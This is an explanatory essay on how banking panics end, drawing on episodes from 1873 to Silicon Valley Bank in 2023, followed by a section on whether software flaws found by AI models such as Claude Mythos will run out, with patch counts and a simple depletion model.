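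Panic reached Mississippi on 19 December, when the state closed three banks. Rumours spread from town to town, and within weeks four in ten of the state's banks had closed, at least temporarily.

| Year from July | Banks that suspended, south (Atlanta) | Banks that suspended, north (St. Louis) |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| 1930–31 | 14.2% | 39.5% |
| 1931–32 | 14.9% | 11.8% |

The timing is good evidence that lending made the difference. Southern banks had failed more often before the panic, so they were probably not healthier to begin with. The north's disadvantage disappeared after the St. Louis Fed relaxed its policy in July 1931. Richardson and Troost also found the gap during the panic among banks within 50 miles of the border, where farms and businesses were similar on both sides.

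Lending also prevented some failures rather than just postponing them. By mid-1933, 34 percent of the north's banks had closed permanently, compared with 27 percent of the south's. This gap is much smaller than the gap in suspensions during the panic because many of the suspended banks later reopened.

### The Federal Reserve in 2008

The Fed acted very differently in the crisis of 2007–09, when losses on American mortgages made lenders afraid to lend to each other. At first, few banks would borrow directly from the Fed because borrowing looked like a sign of trouble, so in December 2007 it began to auction loans. *Unprecedented Actions* (Mishkin and White, 2014) reports that the auctions started at $20 billion and rose to more than $400 billion. From March 2008 the Fed also lent to investment banks, which had no ordinary depositors but relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse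 to renew.

The Fed lent freely, but not at a high rate. By March its rate on direct loans was only a quarter of a percentage point above its target for overnight lending between banks, and the loans it auctioned were cheaper still. The economists Allan Meltzer and John Taylor criticised the Fed for abandoning Bagehot's rule. Mishkin and White reply that central banks have often broken the rule in a crisis, and say they found precedents for everything unusual the Fed did.

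The effect of this lending is harder to judge because every part of the country received it. The worst of the panic came in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, after nine months of auctions. Lending could replace the cash that frightened investors had withdrawn, but not the money banks had lost on housing. Governments also used guarantees and stress tests to persuade people that the remaining banks were sound.

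### What happens without a lender

In the example, a run with no lender ends after the sixtieth withdrawal, when the bank has no cash and no loans left to sell, and the other forty depositors get nothing. This is the closest a run comes to burnout. Diamond and Dybvig argue that the run also harms the wider economy, because a bank that calls in its loans early forces businesses to abandon work that would have been profitable.

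Mississippi came close to this in the winter of 1930–31, although the Atlanta Fed was lending in half the state. When withdrawals died down in February, the state's bank deposits were 55 percent lower than a year earlier, and they stayed near that level until 1934. The surviving banks were just poorer, without the immunity that most people in a population have after a measles epidemic.

Before the Fed opened in 1914, American banks tried to act as their own lender of last resort. Banks in large cities belonged to clearing houses, which settled payments between them. In a panic, a clearing house issued certificates that its members could use in place of cash, and all the members shared the risk. This worked in 1884 and 1890. According to Bordo, clearing houses issued too few certificates too late in 1873, 1893 and 1907, and those panics ended only when banks stopped exchanging deposits for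 cash. Clearing houses could only share out their members' resources, so they couldn't meet a nationwide demand for cash.

### Do runs really destroy sound banks?

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the bank's investments are riskless, as noted in an essay reprinted by AIER, an American economic research institute. Only a run can therefore make the bank fail. George Selgin, an economist who favours banking with few legal restrictions, argues that panic alone seldom destroys sound banks. He blames America's frequent panics on its laws, such as those that stopped banks from branching nationwide. In the 1920s nearly 6,000 American banks failed, most of them small rural banks without branches. Canada's banks had branches nationwide, and only one failed, because of fraud.

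The best evidence on this question comes from *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), which covers what creditors recovered from failed American banks before deposit insurance began in 1934. They recovered an average of 75 cents on the dollar, and 72 cents where withdrawals had been heavy. If a bank's loans had been good and only the run had ruined it, patient collection of those loans should have repaid nearly everyone. Bank examiners named a run or a shortage of cash as the cause in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures, most of them before the Depression.

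A low recovery doesn't prove that a bank was insolvent before the run, because failure itself can destroy value. A bank that repaid 82 cents on the dollar might have been solvent if closing it destroyed a fifth of its value. Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on solvent banks caused 8 percent of failures if closure destroyed no value, and 22 percent if it destroyed a fifth.

*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), by the same economists, used AI to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Most did not end in failure. When depositors ran on banks in the weakest tenth, 59 percent of those banks failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom did. The paper identifies 53 runs that began with a false rumour or confusion, the closest real cases to Diamond and Dybvig's model. Only 11 percent of those banks failed, and those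 that did were weak or fraudulent.

Milton Friedman's famous example of a "perfectly good bank" brought down by a run is also much weaker than it once seemed. Historians later found that the bank, the Bank of United States, which failed in New York in December 1930, had large property loans in a falling market and had used fraud to hide its weakness.

One reply from defenders of emergency lending is that sound banks often survived because they got help. They borrowed from other banks or received new money from their owners, and 28 percent of the runs that banks survived involved a temporary suspension. So we can't infer from strong banks' low failure rate how they would fare without help, though their survival does show that the help need not come from a central bank.

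Another reply is that lending has saved banks even when the losses were real. Bad news about an industry can make depositors doubt a bank that is still solvent. In 1929 a fruit fly infestation led the government to destroy citrus groves in Florida, and depositors ran on banks in and around Tampa. The Atlanta Fed rushed in currency. *Arresting Banking Panics* (Carlson, Mitchener and Richardson, 2010) estimates that twice as many banks would have failed without this help.

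Banks that survive a panic still lose deposits and have less to lend, so counting only failed banks understates the harm. Mitchener and Richardson estimate that the panics of 1929–32 reduced American bank lending by 13 percent and the money supply by 36 percent. *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression* attributes more than twice as much of the fall in lending to deposits lost by surviving banks as to loans trapped in failed banks.

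There is strong evidence against the idea that a rumour can easily bring down a healthy banking system, but the evidence is weaker on what happens when many banks are in trouble at once. Correia and colleagues found more failures at the height of the Depression than banks' earlier accounts would predict, which could mean that panic and falling asset prices caused some banks to fail that would otherwise have survived. They also cite research on 46 countries in which banking crises without any panic still led to severe falls in credit and output, so a central bank that stopped every run would still have to deal with the losses.

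### Does rescue encourage risk?

If a bank expects a rescue, its owners can keep the profits from risky loans and leave others with much of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Diamond and Dybvig add that banks may all take the same risk, because a central bank is more likely to rescue them if they get into trouble together.

Good evidence that protection can have this effect comes from deposit insurance rather than emergency loans. Some American states insured deposits before the federal government did. During the farming boom of the First World War, insured banks in those states lent more and kept smaller reserves of cash and capital, and many failed when farm prices fell.

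Mississippi provides a rough test of whether emergency lending creates moral hazard, meaning that banks take more risk because they expect help. The Atlanta Fed had lent freely in four panics between 1913 and 1929, so bankers in southern Mississippi had good reason to expect help. In 1929 their banks' capital averaged 11 percent of assets, compared with 13 percent for banks in the north of the state. Moral hazard could explain the difference, but a gap this small could have many other causes. Even if the southern banks did take more risk, fewer of them had failed by 1933.

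Bagehot's terms are meant to limit the problem. In the example, a bank that borrows $80 at 10 percent pays $8 of its $10 surplus in interest, so the rescue is expensive for its owners. The Bank of England let Overend, Gurney fail and still protected the rest of the market. This discipline weakens when the central bank lends cheaply or rescues insolvent firms. Some economists think it should rescue an insolvent firm if the firm's collapse would frighten everyone else. Mishkin and White accept such rescues only if the authorities then act to curb risk-taking.

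### What emergency lending requires

Central bank lending is enough on its own only when a bank is short of cash and has not suffered a real loss. In a panic, banks often have both problems. Lending can then stop the withdrawals while someone else, usually taxpayers or the banks' owners, covers the loss.

The lender also has to be able to value the collateral quickly. In 1890 the London bank Baring Brothers ran short of cash after lending heavily in Argentina. The Bank of England had time to audit Barings' books before the news became public, and judged that Barings could eventually pay its debts. But the economist Charles Goodhart argues that central banks usually have to decide while they suspect a bank may be insolvent but don't know how bad things are. Sometimes nobody can value the assets at all. In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds because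 it could no longer value the mortgage investments they held.

Finally, depositors must believe that the lender can lend more than a run would withdraw. A central bank can meet this condition only in the currency it creates. In 2008 Iceland's central bank could issue as many krónur as it liked, but the country's three largest banks owed much of their debt in euros, pounds and dollars, and all three collapsed within days of each other.

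## What makes depositors believe the danger has passed?

Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, American depositors had no central bank to rescue them, yet even the worst panics ended and people returned their cash to the banks. Several later panics ended soon after officials made a promise or published test results, sometimes before they had spent any money. In each case, people changed their minds about what would happen to money left in a bank.

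### Why refusing to pay can stop a run

A bank suspends convertibility when it temporarily refuses to turn deposits into cash. This can protect depositors, even though it seems like what they fear.

The bank in the previous section has 100 depositors, $20 in cash, and loans that will pay $90 in a year. Suppose it pays the first 20 people who ask and then stops withdrawals until the loans are repaid. It never has to sell a loan cheaply, so however many people panic today, it can pay the other 80 their $1.05 each, or $84 in total. A depositor who can wait therefore has no reason to join the queue.

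But if 30 people need money that day, ten of them can't get it. And if the loans will pay only $60, those who wait get 75 cents each, so depositors still do better by being among the first 20. Suspension gives a sound bank time, but depositors still have to be convinced that the bank is sound.

### How New York's banks did it

*How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) traces how the New York Clearing House, one of the bank associations described in the previous section, responded to five panics. The Clearing House took much the same steps in the three severe ones, in 1873, 1893 and 1907.

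Members normally had to publish their loans, cash and deposits every week. In a panic, depositors would have used those figures to run on the weakest bank and then the next weakest, so the clearing house first stopped publishing figures for individual banks. In 1893 and 1907, it still published totals for all its members together.

The clearing house also issued loan certificates, which members accepted from each other in place of cash. A bank short of cash handed over collateral and received certificates for up to 75 percent of the collateral's market value, at 6 or 7 percent interest. If a borrowing bank failed and its collateral fell short, the surviving members shared the loss in proportion to their capital. The banks in effect became one large bank, so depositors only had to judge whether the group as a whole was sound. The clearing house usually kept the borrowing banks' names secret.

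Then the banks stopped paying out cash freely. This was illegal, but nobody enforced the law, and the clearing house never announced the restriction. Depositors could still pay by certified cheque, which a bank stamped "Payable through the Clearing House". The recipient could deposit the cheque at any member bank but could not demand cash for it.

Meanwhile, clearing house committees examined banks that were subject to rumours. When a bank passed, the committee announced that it was sound and gave no details, but its private opinion could be much harsher. In November 1881, when there was no general panic, a committee certified that Tradesmen's National Bank was "entirely sound". Five days later, the clearing house's minutes recorded that the committee had warned the bank's officers of disaster unless they changed how they ran it.

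### The price of cash

During a suspension, people who needed notes and coins had to buy them from brokers, who charged a fee called the currency premium. The premium peaked at about 5 percent in all three panics. At that rate, an employer who needed $1,000 in cash for wages paid for it with a certified cheque for $1,050.

The premium on cash was a rough public measure of fear. At 5 percent, a certified cheque for $1 was worth about 95 cents in cash. Part of the difference reflected the risk that the clearing house would fail. Gorton and Tallman put that risk as high as 80 percent, but the premium alone can't establish the figure, because an expected loss of 5 cents could mean an 80 percent chance of losing about 6 cents or a 5 percent chance of losing everything. Some buyers also paid the premium just because they needed cash for wages, whatever they thought of the banks.

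When the premium on cash reached zero, people no longer valued cash above a claim on the banks. The banks could then start paying out cash again without causing a rush.

| | 1873 | 1893 | 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing house stops publishing single banks' figures | 20 September | 17 June | 26 October |
| First loan certificates | 20 September | 21 June | 26 October |
| Suspension | 22 September | 3 August | 26 October |
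| Premium reaches zero | 23 October | 2 September | 28 December |
| Cash payments resume | 1 November | 2 September | 1 January 1908 |
| Single banks' figures return | 6 December | 4 November | 8 February 1908 |

Gorton and Tallman conclude that confidence returned before banks resumed payments. The dates only partly support this. In 1893 both happened on the same day, and their weekly figures for 1907 still show a small premium on cash in the week that payments resumed. The dates are also approximate, because banks resumed payments without announcing it. And the premium should vanish anyway once people expect to be able to withdraw cash from a bank the following week without paying extra.

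The supply of cash was also growing. Gold coin counted as cash, so the premium on cash made it profitable to ship gold from London. Normally an importer made money only if a British pound cost less than about $4.835. With a 4 percent premium, the gold in a pound, worth $4.87 as coin, bought $5.06 in certified cheques, so importers could profit even when a pound cost more than $4.90. About $24 million in gold had reached New York by 21 August 1893. In 1907 the total reached $89 million by late December.

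This part of the panic's ending was close to burnout, because the shortage of cash raised its price, which attracted more cash. Importers wanted a profit and did not have to care whether the panic ended.

Gorton and Tallman treat the gold as a signal that foreigners trusted the banks, but it was also money that banks could pay out. In their data, the premium tended to fall by about 0.8 percentage points in a week when the banks' reserves grew by an extra $10 million. With only 22 weeks of data, this can't show how much of the gold's effect came from reassuring people rather than from giving banks more money to pay out. In 1873 the United States was off the gold standard, so the premium did not attract gold in the same way, and member banks pooled their cash instead.

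The clearing house's methods did little lasting damage to its members. By Gorton and Tallman's count, only five members failed during or soon after the five panics, although this omits some that closed, such as the National Bank of the Commonwealth in 1873. No one lost money on the certificates. The certificates worked without a suspension in 1884 and 1890, but those panics may have been milder. A Cato Institute review of a later book by Gorton and Tallman criticizes them for never clearly explaining what makes a panic severe.

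### The bank holiday of 1933

On 14 February 1933, the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to prevent one in Detroit from failing. People elsewhere took this as proof that banks were unsafe. Ohio's governor announced his state had no need to do the same. Maryland's governor said nothing justified the withdrawals there, but closed his state's banks. By 4 March, every state had restricted withdrawals. In the month to 8 March, the cash held by the public rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion.

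Franklin Roosevelt, the new president, closed every bank in the country on 6 March. In a radio talk on 12 March he said that only sound banks would reopen, and that it was "safer to keep your money in a reopened bank than under the mattress". Banks began to reopen the next day, and people queued to put their money back. By the end of March they had returned two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn since early February.

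Closing the banks started a panic in February but ended one in March. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that the March closure worked because Roosevelt had in effect guaranteed every deposit. A law passed on 9 March let the Fed issue new currency against banks' ordinary assets, without gold behind it, and let the government put capital into weak banks. The Fed's regional banks still worried about losing money on risky loans, so Roosevelt promised in a telegram to ask Congress to cover their losses. The public did not know about the telegram, but newspapers reported that the law amounted to a guarantee.

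The inspections alone could not have convinced anyone who thought about them, since no one could examine thousands of banks in a week. The Cato Institute notes that the banking system that reopened was essentially the one that had collapsed. But the worst banks stayed shut, and in mid-April 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed.

The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore argue that the bank holiday mattered little, and that share prices recovered later in 1933 because Roosevelt let the dollar fall. Silber replies that share prices had already jumped 15 percent on 15 March, the day the stock exchange reopened. That jump is barely statistically significant once he allows for the days the market was closed. The return of cash is better evidence, because it began immediately. But Treasury rules forbade banks to pay out money they thought people meant to hoard, which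 must have discouraged some withdrawals.

### The stress tests of 2009

By early 2009 the US government had put money into banks, guaranteed some of their debts and lent to them on a huge scale. Investors still doubted the banks because nobody knew how much more they would lose. In February officials announced a stress test, which estimates how much a bank would lose in a deep recession and whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. The test covered the 19 largest banking companies, which held about two-thirds of the industry's assets.

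*The supervisory capital assessment program* (Bernanke, 2010) describes the bank stress test results that the Fed published in May 2009, when Bernanke was its chairman. The 19 companies tested could lose about $600 billion in a deep recession, and ten of them needed to raise a combined $75 billion. The government would provide any of that capital that private investors did not. Nearly all the companies that needed capital raised it from investors, and within a year the 19 had added more than $200 billion.

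Share prices suggest that investors learned something new from the test. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) reports that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Shares in those banks rose relative to other banks' shares when the results came out, probably because the shortfalls were smaller than investors had feared. After accounting for investors' expectations, the paper finds that shares in banks with larger shortfalls did worse.

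The same shares had also risen in late February, when officials explained the terms of government support and said they would not use the results to nationalise banks. That was good news for shareholders whether or not the banks were sound. Share prices in general began to rise in early March, two months before the results. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2013), Bernanke called the test one of the crisis's "critical turning points", but he had run it and is not a neutral judge. Earlier measures had also averted the banks' collapse in the autumn of 2008. The test more plausibly explains why banks could raise private money in 2009 than why the panic stopped.

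### A pledge that cost nothing

In 2012 investors were demanding ever higher interest rates to lend to Spain and Italy. High rates make a government's debts harder to repay, which gives lenders a reason to demand still higher ones. Spain could not print euros, so its own central bank could not promise to lend without limit.

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Spain's ten-year borrowing rate, which had been about 7.6 percent two days earlier, fell below 7 percent. It rose above 7 percent again on 2 August, when Draghi announced no immediate purchases. On 6 September the ECB set out a programme to buy, without a preset limit, the bonds of any government that accepted a rescue agreement. Spain's rate had fallen to about 5.3 percent by the end of the year, and the ECB has never bought a bond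 under the programme.

The ECB had already spent about €220 billion on government bonds since 2010 without ending the crisis. It had described those purchases as limited and temporary, so investors had to wonder what would happen when they stopped. When Greece defaulted in March 2012, the ECB avoided losses on its bonds, which left private lenders with larger ones. Under the new programme, it promised to rank equally with other lenders.

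The sharp falls in bond yields on 26 July and in early September 2012 are hard to explain without the ECB's announcements, but there was other good news that year. European leaders had agreed in June to create a joint bank supervisor. In September the Fed began buying more bonds, which pushed investors towards riskier ones elsewhere, and a €500 billion rescue fund opened in October.

### Silicon Valley Bank

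Silicon Valley Bank, in California, had about $175 billion in deposits, mostly from technology companies. More than 90 percent of the money was uninsured because it was above the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance. The bank had bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital.

The next day, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive asked customers to stay calm. They withdrew $42 billion that day, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100 billion the following morning. Regulators closed the bank before it could pay. In 1884, Metropolitan National Bank in New York lost 77 percent of its deposits in two weeks. Silicon Valley Bank was about to lose more than 80 percent in two days because customers could talk to each other online and move millions from their phones.

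On Sunday 12 March the government announced that all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which regulators had just closed, would have their money on Monday. An insurance fund that banks pay into would bear the cost. The Fed also offered to lend to any bank against government bonds at their face value, even if the bonds would sell for less.

Withdrawals slowed, but not immediately. Small American banks lost roughly $120 billion in deposits in the week to 15 March, and then their deposits steadied. First Republic, another Californian bank, kept losing deposits even after 11 large banks placed $30 billion with it, and it failed on 1 May. The guarantee covered only two banks, both already closed, so customers of other banks had to guess whether the government would protect their deposits too. On 22 March the Treasury secretary said she was not considering insuring all deposits,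 and bank shares fell.

Falling interest rates may also have helped. The rate on two-year government bonds dropped by about a percentage point in three trading days, which raised the value of the bonds that had caused the trouble. The guarantee, the Fed's loans and the fall in rates came at almost the same time, so the evidence doesn't show how much each one helped.

### Announcements that failed

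In October 1907 depositors ran on the Trust Company of America, which did not belong to the clearing house. A state examiner found its loans sound, and J. P. Morgan's bank agreed to lend it $1 million, but depositors still withdrew $13 million the next day and $9 million the day after. Gorton and Tallman report that runs on New York's trust companies died down only in November, once the trusts had put up $25 million to help the ones in trouble.

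Promising a bank a loan can start a run on it. In September 2007, news broke that the Bank of England was supporting Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank. Depositors queued outside its branches for days, partly because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full. The queues disappeared after the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits on 17 September.

Europe's 2010 stress test failed for a different reason. Of 91 banks, 84 passed, including Ireland's two largest. Within four months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. The test had been lenient about how much banks might lose on government debt, and after Ireland's rescue a pass was little evidence that a bank was sound.

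### Should anyone see the details?

Clearing houses calmed depositors by hiding information about individual banks, while the American stress test calmed investors by publishing it. Either approach can work, depending on whether the banks as a group are sound and whether anyone can pay to rescue those that aren't.

Suppose ten banks each owe their depositors $100 million. Nine have assets worth $106 million and one has assets worth only $50 million. Together they have $1,004 million and owe $1,000 million. If they guarantee each other's debts, every depositor who waits gets paid. Depositors don't need to know which bank is weak, and naming it would just start a run.

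Now suppose two of the banks are weak. The group has $948 million, so its joint guarantee is worth about 95 cents on the dollar. Keeping their names secret makes people suspicious of all ten banks, and the eight sound ones struggle to borrow. Publishing the names would let the eight borrow more easily, but the depositors of the other two will run unless someone finds $100 million to repay them.

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models a government's choice of how much to reveal about the health of its banks. If lenders can't tell the weak banks (the "lemons") from the strong ones, and think too many are weak, they stop lending to all of them. Disclosure lets strong banks borrow again but exposes weak ones to runs. A government that can afford to guarantee deposits can risk a tough stress test. One that can't has to avoid disclosure and support credit in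 other ways. The government with more money may end up spending less, because an honest test can make a rescue unnecessary.

Their theory fits what happened in 2009 and afterwards. The United States had money ready and published detailed stress-test results. European officials ran a test in 2009 without publishing the results, then a weak one in 2010. The ECB ran a much tougher review in 2014, after Europe had its rescue fund and the bond-buying pledge. But these few cases helped inspire the theory, so they are weak evidence for it. Heitz and Wheeler note that studies of how share prices responded to American and European tests disagree about how much investors learned.

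In *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* (2020), Gorton and Ordoñez make a stronger case for secrecy. They argue that when a central bank hides which banks borrow from it, the average bank looks safer, so lenders have less reason to investigate any of them. They say the stigma of borrowing is useful because it stops healthy borrowers from advertising their loans. The American Economic Association's *Quietly preventing a bank run* (2020) adds that secrecy may encourage banks to take more risk, and that political pressure can make secrecy impossible. Congress, for example, forced the government to name the banks it rescued in 2008.

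It is uncertain how much banks fear being seen to borrow from the Fed. *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies* (Hu and Zhang, 2025) points out that in 2008–10 banks avoided the Fed's ordinary loans but bid for the ones it auctioned, although the borrowing requirements were the same. This looks like stigma, but *Stigma and the Discount Window* (Scott, 2026) argues that banks may avoid the ordinary loans simply because they can get better terms elsewhere.

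In practice, secrecy and disclosure overlap. Clearing houses published totals and the names of banks that passed an examination. In 2008 the American authorities kept borrowers' names secret and banned bets against the shares of 797 financial companies. They published the stress test results later, once they had the money to deal with bad ones. Secrecy seems most useful early in a panic, while officials are finding out which banks are weak and arranging the money to support them. The longer the secrecy lasts, the more people may suspect that the facts are bad.

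### When belief is enough

If a finance minister convinces depositors that a solvent bank is safe, they stop withdrawing and the bank becomes safer. But a promise can remove only the danger that fear creates. In 2023 the deposit insurance fund still lost about $20 billion on Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's bonds had lost value. In an epidemic, reassurance can increase the danger. If a health minister convinces people that an outbreak is over while the virus is still spreading, they meet more often and Rt rises.

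People also have to know that the speaker is genuine and has the power to act. In November 1890, when a real increase in the Bank of England's interest rate had already made traders nervous, the New York Stock Exchange received a false report that the Bank had raised the rate to 7 percent. Roosevelt spoke to the country by radio, and newspapers printed the law behind his promise. Forgery is a larger problem now that AI can imitate an official's voice.

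As with emergency lending, the promise needs more money behind it than frightened people could demand. It also has to cover those people. Morgan's $1 million was far too little for the Trust Company of America. In 2023 the government had enough money, but its promise did not clearly cover First Republic's customers.

It also helps if people can see the danger receding. Depositors could follow the currency premium in the newspapers in 1907, and investors could watch Spain's borrowing rate fall in 2012. But a public measure can spread fear when it gets worse, as falling bank shares did in March 2023. This is why clearing houses published the group's totals but hid figures that would have singled out its weakest members.

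The hardest test of depositors' confidence is whether they run again when the support ends. Each time New York's banks resumed cash payments, the queues did not return. The Fed stopped making its special loans in March 2024, and no new run followed. The guarantee of 1933 was never tested this way, because federal deposit insurance replaced it in January 1934. About 1,700 American banks a year suspended business in 1930–32, compared with about 45 a year in 1934–40.

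## Do AI-driven harms run out of targets?

Of the four AI-driven harms, attacks through software flaws are the easiest to test for depletion, because companies and public agencies count flaws as they publish them. These attacks can run out of targets only under the same conditions as an epidemic: a finite pool of targets, lasting protection, few new targets and slow change.

Attackers can draw on flaws that nobody has found yet or on computers that still run a flawed program after its maker has issued a patch. Both supplies could run out. The first shrinks when someone finds a flaw, and the second shrinks when a computer's owner installs the patch.

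### The case that flaws will run out

In early 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, searched its code with AI models from the company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 that April. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find all of them. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it.)

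Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one flaw that defenders had missed. If a machine can cheaply find everything an expert can, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos could not, and Mythos had found none that an elite researcher would have missed. Mozilla expects this to remain true because programmers build software like Firefox in modules so people can reason about each part.

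Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research unit, also expect the surge to level off. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, explains that AI is mostly working through a backlog of old code in widely used products. Once that backlog is cleared and developers check new code with AI before releasing it, there should be less to find. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes Talos's precedent, format string flaws, which let an attacker's text act as commands. They emerged as a new class in 2000, and discoveries climbed until 2005 and then declined. But format string flaws are one narrow kind of mistake that automatic checks can catch fairly easily, while AI is now searching for every known kind at once.

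### New code and better models

Software flaws may not run out, because programmers keep adding new ones. Catanzaro (2026) opens *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* with the view that developers of GNOME, a Linux desktop, will keep writing insecure code in older programming languages however hard they try. AI could make this worse by writing more code than people can review. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that software may outgrow human comprehension, and that flaws may then become more complex as fast as AI gets better at finding them. But AI can also check code before its release, so nobody knows yet whether it will raise or lower the number of new flaws.

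Another reply is that each better model finds flaws its predecessors missed. The older model found 22 flaws in Firefox 148, but most of the 271 later found in Firefox 150 were probably already there, since the releases are only two versions apart. The security site WeLiveSecurity describes a similar rise at Arizona State University, where Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students searched the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. With older GPT models they found about 300 flaws, compared with a reported 479 for Mythos. They then organised the models' work in a similar way to Mythos's and found about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of known flaws, the total reached about 1,000. The total rose with each improvement in method, and the last figure is no more likely than the first to include every flaw.

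Better models can also make old flaws more dangerous. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh compare how well two models turned the same Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working attacks. A flaw that is practically useless to attackers one month can therefore become usable a few months later, even if the code hasn't changed.

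### A pool that refills

A simple model shows how a pool of flaws can shrink a great deal without ever emptying. Let V be the number of undiscovered flaws, a the number that programmers add each month, and d the share of V that people find each month. If software makers fix everything that people find, then each month:

V changes by a − dV

Suppose the stock of undiscovered flaws, V, is 10,000. Programmers add 100 flaws a month, and people find 1 percent of the stock each month, so the stock stays at 10,000. If AI raises the monthly discovery rate, d, to 10 percent, people find 1,000 flaws in the first month instead of 100, although the software is no worse. The stock then shrinks, and so does the number of flaws found each month.

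| Months since d rose | Flaws left | Finds that month | Flaws left if a triples | Finds that month if a triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 5,800 | 580 | 6,700 | 670 |
| 12 | 3,500 | 350 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 24 | 1,700 | 170 | 3,600 | 360 |
| 36 | 1,200 | 120 | 3,200 | 320 |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 300 |

The stock of flaws stops shrinking at V = a/d, when the number found each month equals the number of new ones. An endemic disease reaches its steady level in the same way. In this example, the minimum is 100/0.1, or 1,000 flaws. If AI also triples new flaws to 300 a month, the minimum triples to 3,000.

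Even if Mozilla is right that the number of defects is finite at any moment, defenders may never find the last one. To reach zero, programmers would have to stop adding flaws, or someone would have to find every new flaw before release. The number of flaws would still level off much lower than where it started, even if programmers added them three times as fast.

In the long run, the number of finds is a poor guide to the size of the pool. In the model, finds return to their starting rate of 100 a month even though the pool has shrunk by nine-tenths. If the inflow triples, finds settle at 300 a month, and anyone watching only the finds would think the software had become three times worse.

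### Has the surge peaked?

Microsoft publishes most of its patches once a month. Before June 2026 it averaged about 100 flaws a month, according to Talos. The totals since April are:

| 2026 release | Flaws |
|---|---|
| April | 169 |
| May | 118 |
| June | 206 |
| July | 622 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,094 |

The figures for April and May come from WeLiveSecurity, and those for June, July and September from Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The last two come from Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026). September's total was the year's third record, after June's and July's, so August's must have been lower than July's. Counts differ slightly between sources. Talos lists 975 for September and 1,415 for October, and WeLiveSecurity lists 208 for June, or 571 including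 flaws that were not directly Microsoft's.

November's total was 23 percent below October's. The total may have peaked, but one month's drop is not enough to tell, because it also fell by 30 percent between April and May, just before the surge.

The count of flaws across all software shows no such fall. The main public catalogue gives each flaw a CVE number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 for the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month. If its figures are comparable with CVE.ICU's, new entries have since averaged about 16,000 a month.

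Some of this growth comes from changes in how flaws are counted. The catalogue's managers have let more organisations issue numbers, which raises the total without any change in the software. Mozilla used to group certain flaws that it found internally under one number, and now gives each its own (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). The catalogue can also undercount, because companies don't have to publish flaws they find in their own software.

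Firefox's recent totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reports 76 flaws at the end of September, almost half of them critical. Four weeks later, Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws, none of them critical (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). Mozilla also began releasing new versions more often in September, so each release's total now covers less time than it did in April. We can't tell from these totals whether Firefox has more or fewer undiscovered flaws than it did when Mozilla declared them finite.

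### Why a surge can't show how much is left

The number of finds in a month is d × V, the share of the pool found that month times the pool's size. A thousand finds in the first month of a surge could be 10 percent of a pool of 10,000 or 0.1 percent of a pool of a million, and the count alone doesn't show which. If searching continues at the same rate, monthly finds fall by about two-thirds within a year in the first case. In the second, a year of searching removes about 1 percent of the pool, so finds barely change.

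Better methods can hide depletion. If a new model doubles d just as the stock halves, the number of finds stays the same. The number of finds can also fall without depletion if people search less.

To learn how much is left, someone has to search the same software repeatedly with the same effort. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, explain how to turn the results into an estimate. If each search finds the same share of what remains, and the first finds n₁ flaws and the second n₂, the original pool is:

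N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

In one of their examples, the first search finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, which implies that the pool originally held 320. If AI instead finds 800 and then 720, the pool originally held 8,000. They believe real software is closer to the second example and has far more flaws than anyone used to assume, but they made up the numbers in both.

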